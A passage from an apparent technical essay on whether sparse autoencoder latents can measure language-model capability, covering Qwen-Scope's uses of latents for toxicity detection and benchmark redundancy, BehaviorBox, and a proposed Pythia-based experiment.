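| Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 32K | 50 | Total parameters and architecture |
| Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,048 | 32K | 50 | Total parameters and architecture |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B | 4,096 | 64K | 50 or 100 | Model generation |

In the first two pairs, total parameters rise almost eighteenfold while width, $k$ and the size of the residual stream stay the same, though the number of layers and the architecture still differ. The third pair compares two generations of models of about the same size. If latent counts track capability, they should differ between the generations wherever the benchmark scores do.

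The Qwen team doesn't make these comparisons and focuses on using latents to develop models. It suppresses a latent for Chinese to stop a model from switching to Chinese in the middle of an English answer, uses latents to design safety training data, and builds language-specific latents into a finetuning loss. In reinforcement learning, it activates latents for repetition to generate examples of repetitive text that the model should avoid.

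One of these applications, detecting toxic text, does compare two model sizes, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. The team chose up to ten latents per layer that fire more often on toxic than on clean examples, and flagged a text if any of them fired. At the best layers of both models, this gave an F1 above 0.90 in English. In the larger model, the latents found in different languages overlapped somewhat more, and those found in English worked better on other languages. This is a plausible sign that the larger model has more general features, but the comparison covers only two models, and the larger one has twice as many latents to choose from.

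### Using latents to judge benchmarks

*Qwen-Scope* also uses latents to evaluate benchmarks. It treats the latents that fire on the last token of each question as a record of what the question tests. Let $F(D)$ be the set of latents that fire on at least one question in benchmark $D$, and $c_n$ the average share of this set that $n$ random questions activate. For a benchmark with $N$ questions, redundancy is

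$$\hat{R}(D) = \frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n}{|F(D)|} .$$

For example, if three questions all activate the same 50 latents, each $c_n$ is 1 and the redundancy is $3/50 = 0.06$. If each question activates a different set of 50, the $c_n$ values are 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the redundancy is $2/150$, or about 0.013.

The team compared this with a direct measure of redundancy, based on how few questions are enough to rank a set of models in the same order as the full benchmark. They used 26 checkpoints that differed in amount of training and data mixture. Across 17 benchmarks, the two measures had a rank correlation of about 0.85. Both tend to rise with the number of questions in the benchmark, which could inflate the correlation. But benchmark size can't be the whole explanation, because GSM8K, with 1,319 school maths problems, came out as more redundant than a general-knowledge benchmark with 3,000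 questions.

Latents can also show whether two benchmarks test similar things. MATH, a set of competition problems, activates 63% of the latents that GSM8K does, while GSM8K activates only 10% of those that MATH does. Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, overlap in latents correlated at 0.68 with similarity in the checkpoints' scores. Checkpoints with more training do better on almost everything, which makes even unrelated benchmarks look similar. When the team controlled for this, using MMLU scores as a measure of general ability, the correlation rose to 0.76.

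That confound applies equally to comparisons between models. Latent counts and benchmark scores may both rise with model size and training, in which case they would correlate even if neither affected the other.

*BehaviorBox* (2025) comes closer to comparing models by performance. It trains an SAE on the embeddings of words in context, together with the probabilities that the language models give those words. Its latents can pick out specific kinds of text that one model predicts better than another. But they describe only the text and the models' outputs, so they don't reveal the features inside either model.

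These studies link latents to particular tasks, stages of training or similarities between benchmarks. None of them uses latents to predict the capability of a model that was left out when the prediction was fitted. Whether general capability can be inferred from a latent count is therefore still untested.

### A comparison that would settle it

A good test has to separate capability from size. The Pythia models are suitable because they share their training text and have public checkpoints, so a small model late in training can be compared with a larger one that is equally capable but less trained. It could work as follows:

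1. Take six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and eight checkpoints of each. This gives 48 subject models.
2. Train SAEs at the same relative depth in each, on the same text, with the same two widths, the same $k$ and three random seeds. Repeat some of the runs with $k$ adjusted to give equal reconstruction error, in case larger models have more features active per token.
3. Fix a list of several thousand concepts in advance, from common to rare. Count a concept as recovered only if a latent detects it with both high precision and high recall on new text. Do the same for copies of the models with random weights, to find out how many concepts an SAE recovers from the text alone.
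4. Fit a relation between this count and task scores, then use it to predict the scores of a different family, such as Gemma 3, with SAEs trained by the same recipe.
5. Compare the errors with those of predictions from parameter count, training compute and next-token loss.

The main part needs 288 SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports roughly three H100 hours to train one SAE on 300 million tokens, so training all 288 would take about 860 H100 hours. The 12-billion-parameter model and the concept tests would add to this, but a well-funded academic group could still afford it.

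Next-token loss is the hardest baseline to beat, because it is very easy to measure and already reflects much of what a model has learned. If the latent count improves predictions for the new family beyond what loss provides, latents contain information about capability that simpler measures don't capture. If the count predicts well on its own but adds nothing once loss is included, it is a substitute for loss that is harder to measure. If it changes more with dictionary width or random seed than between strong and weak models of the same size, the argument fails earlier, at the inference from latents to features.
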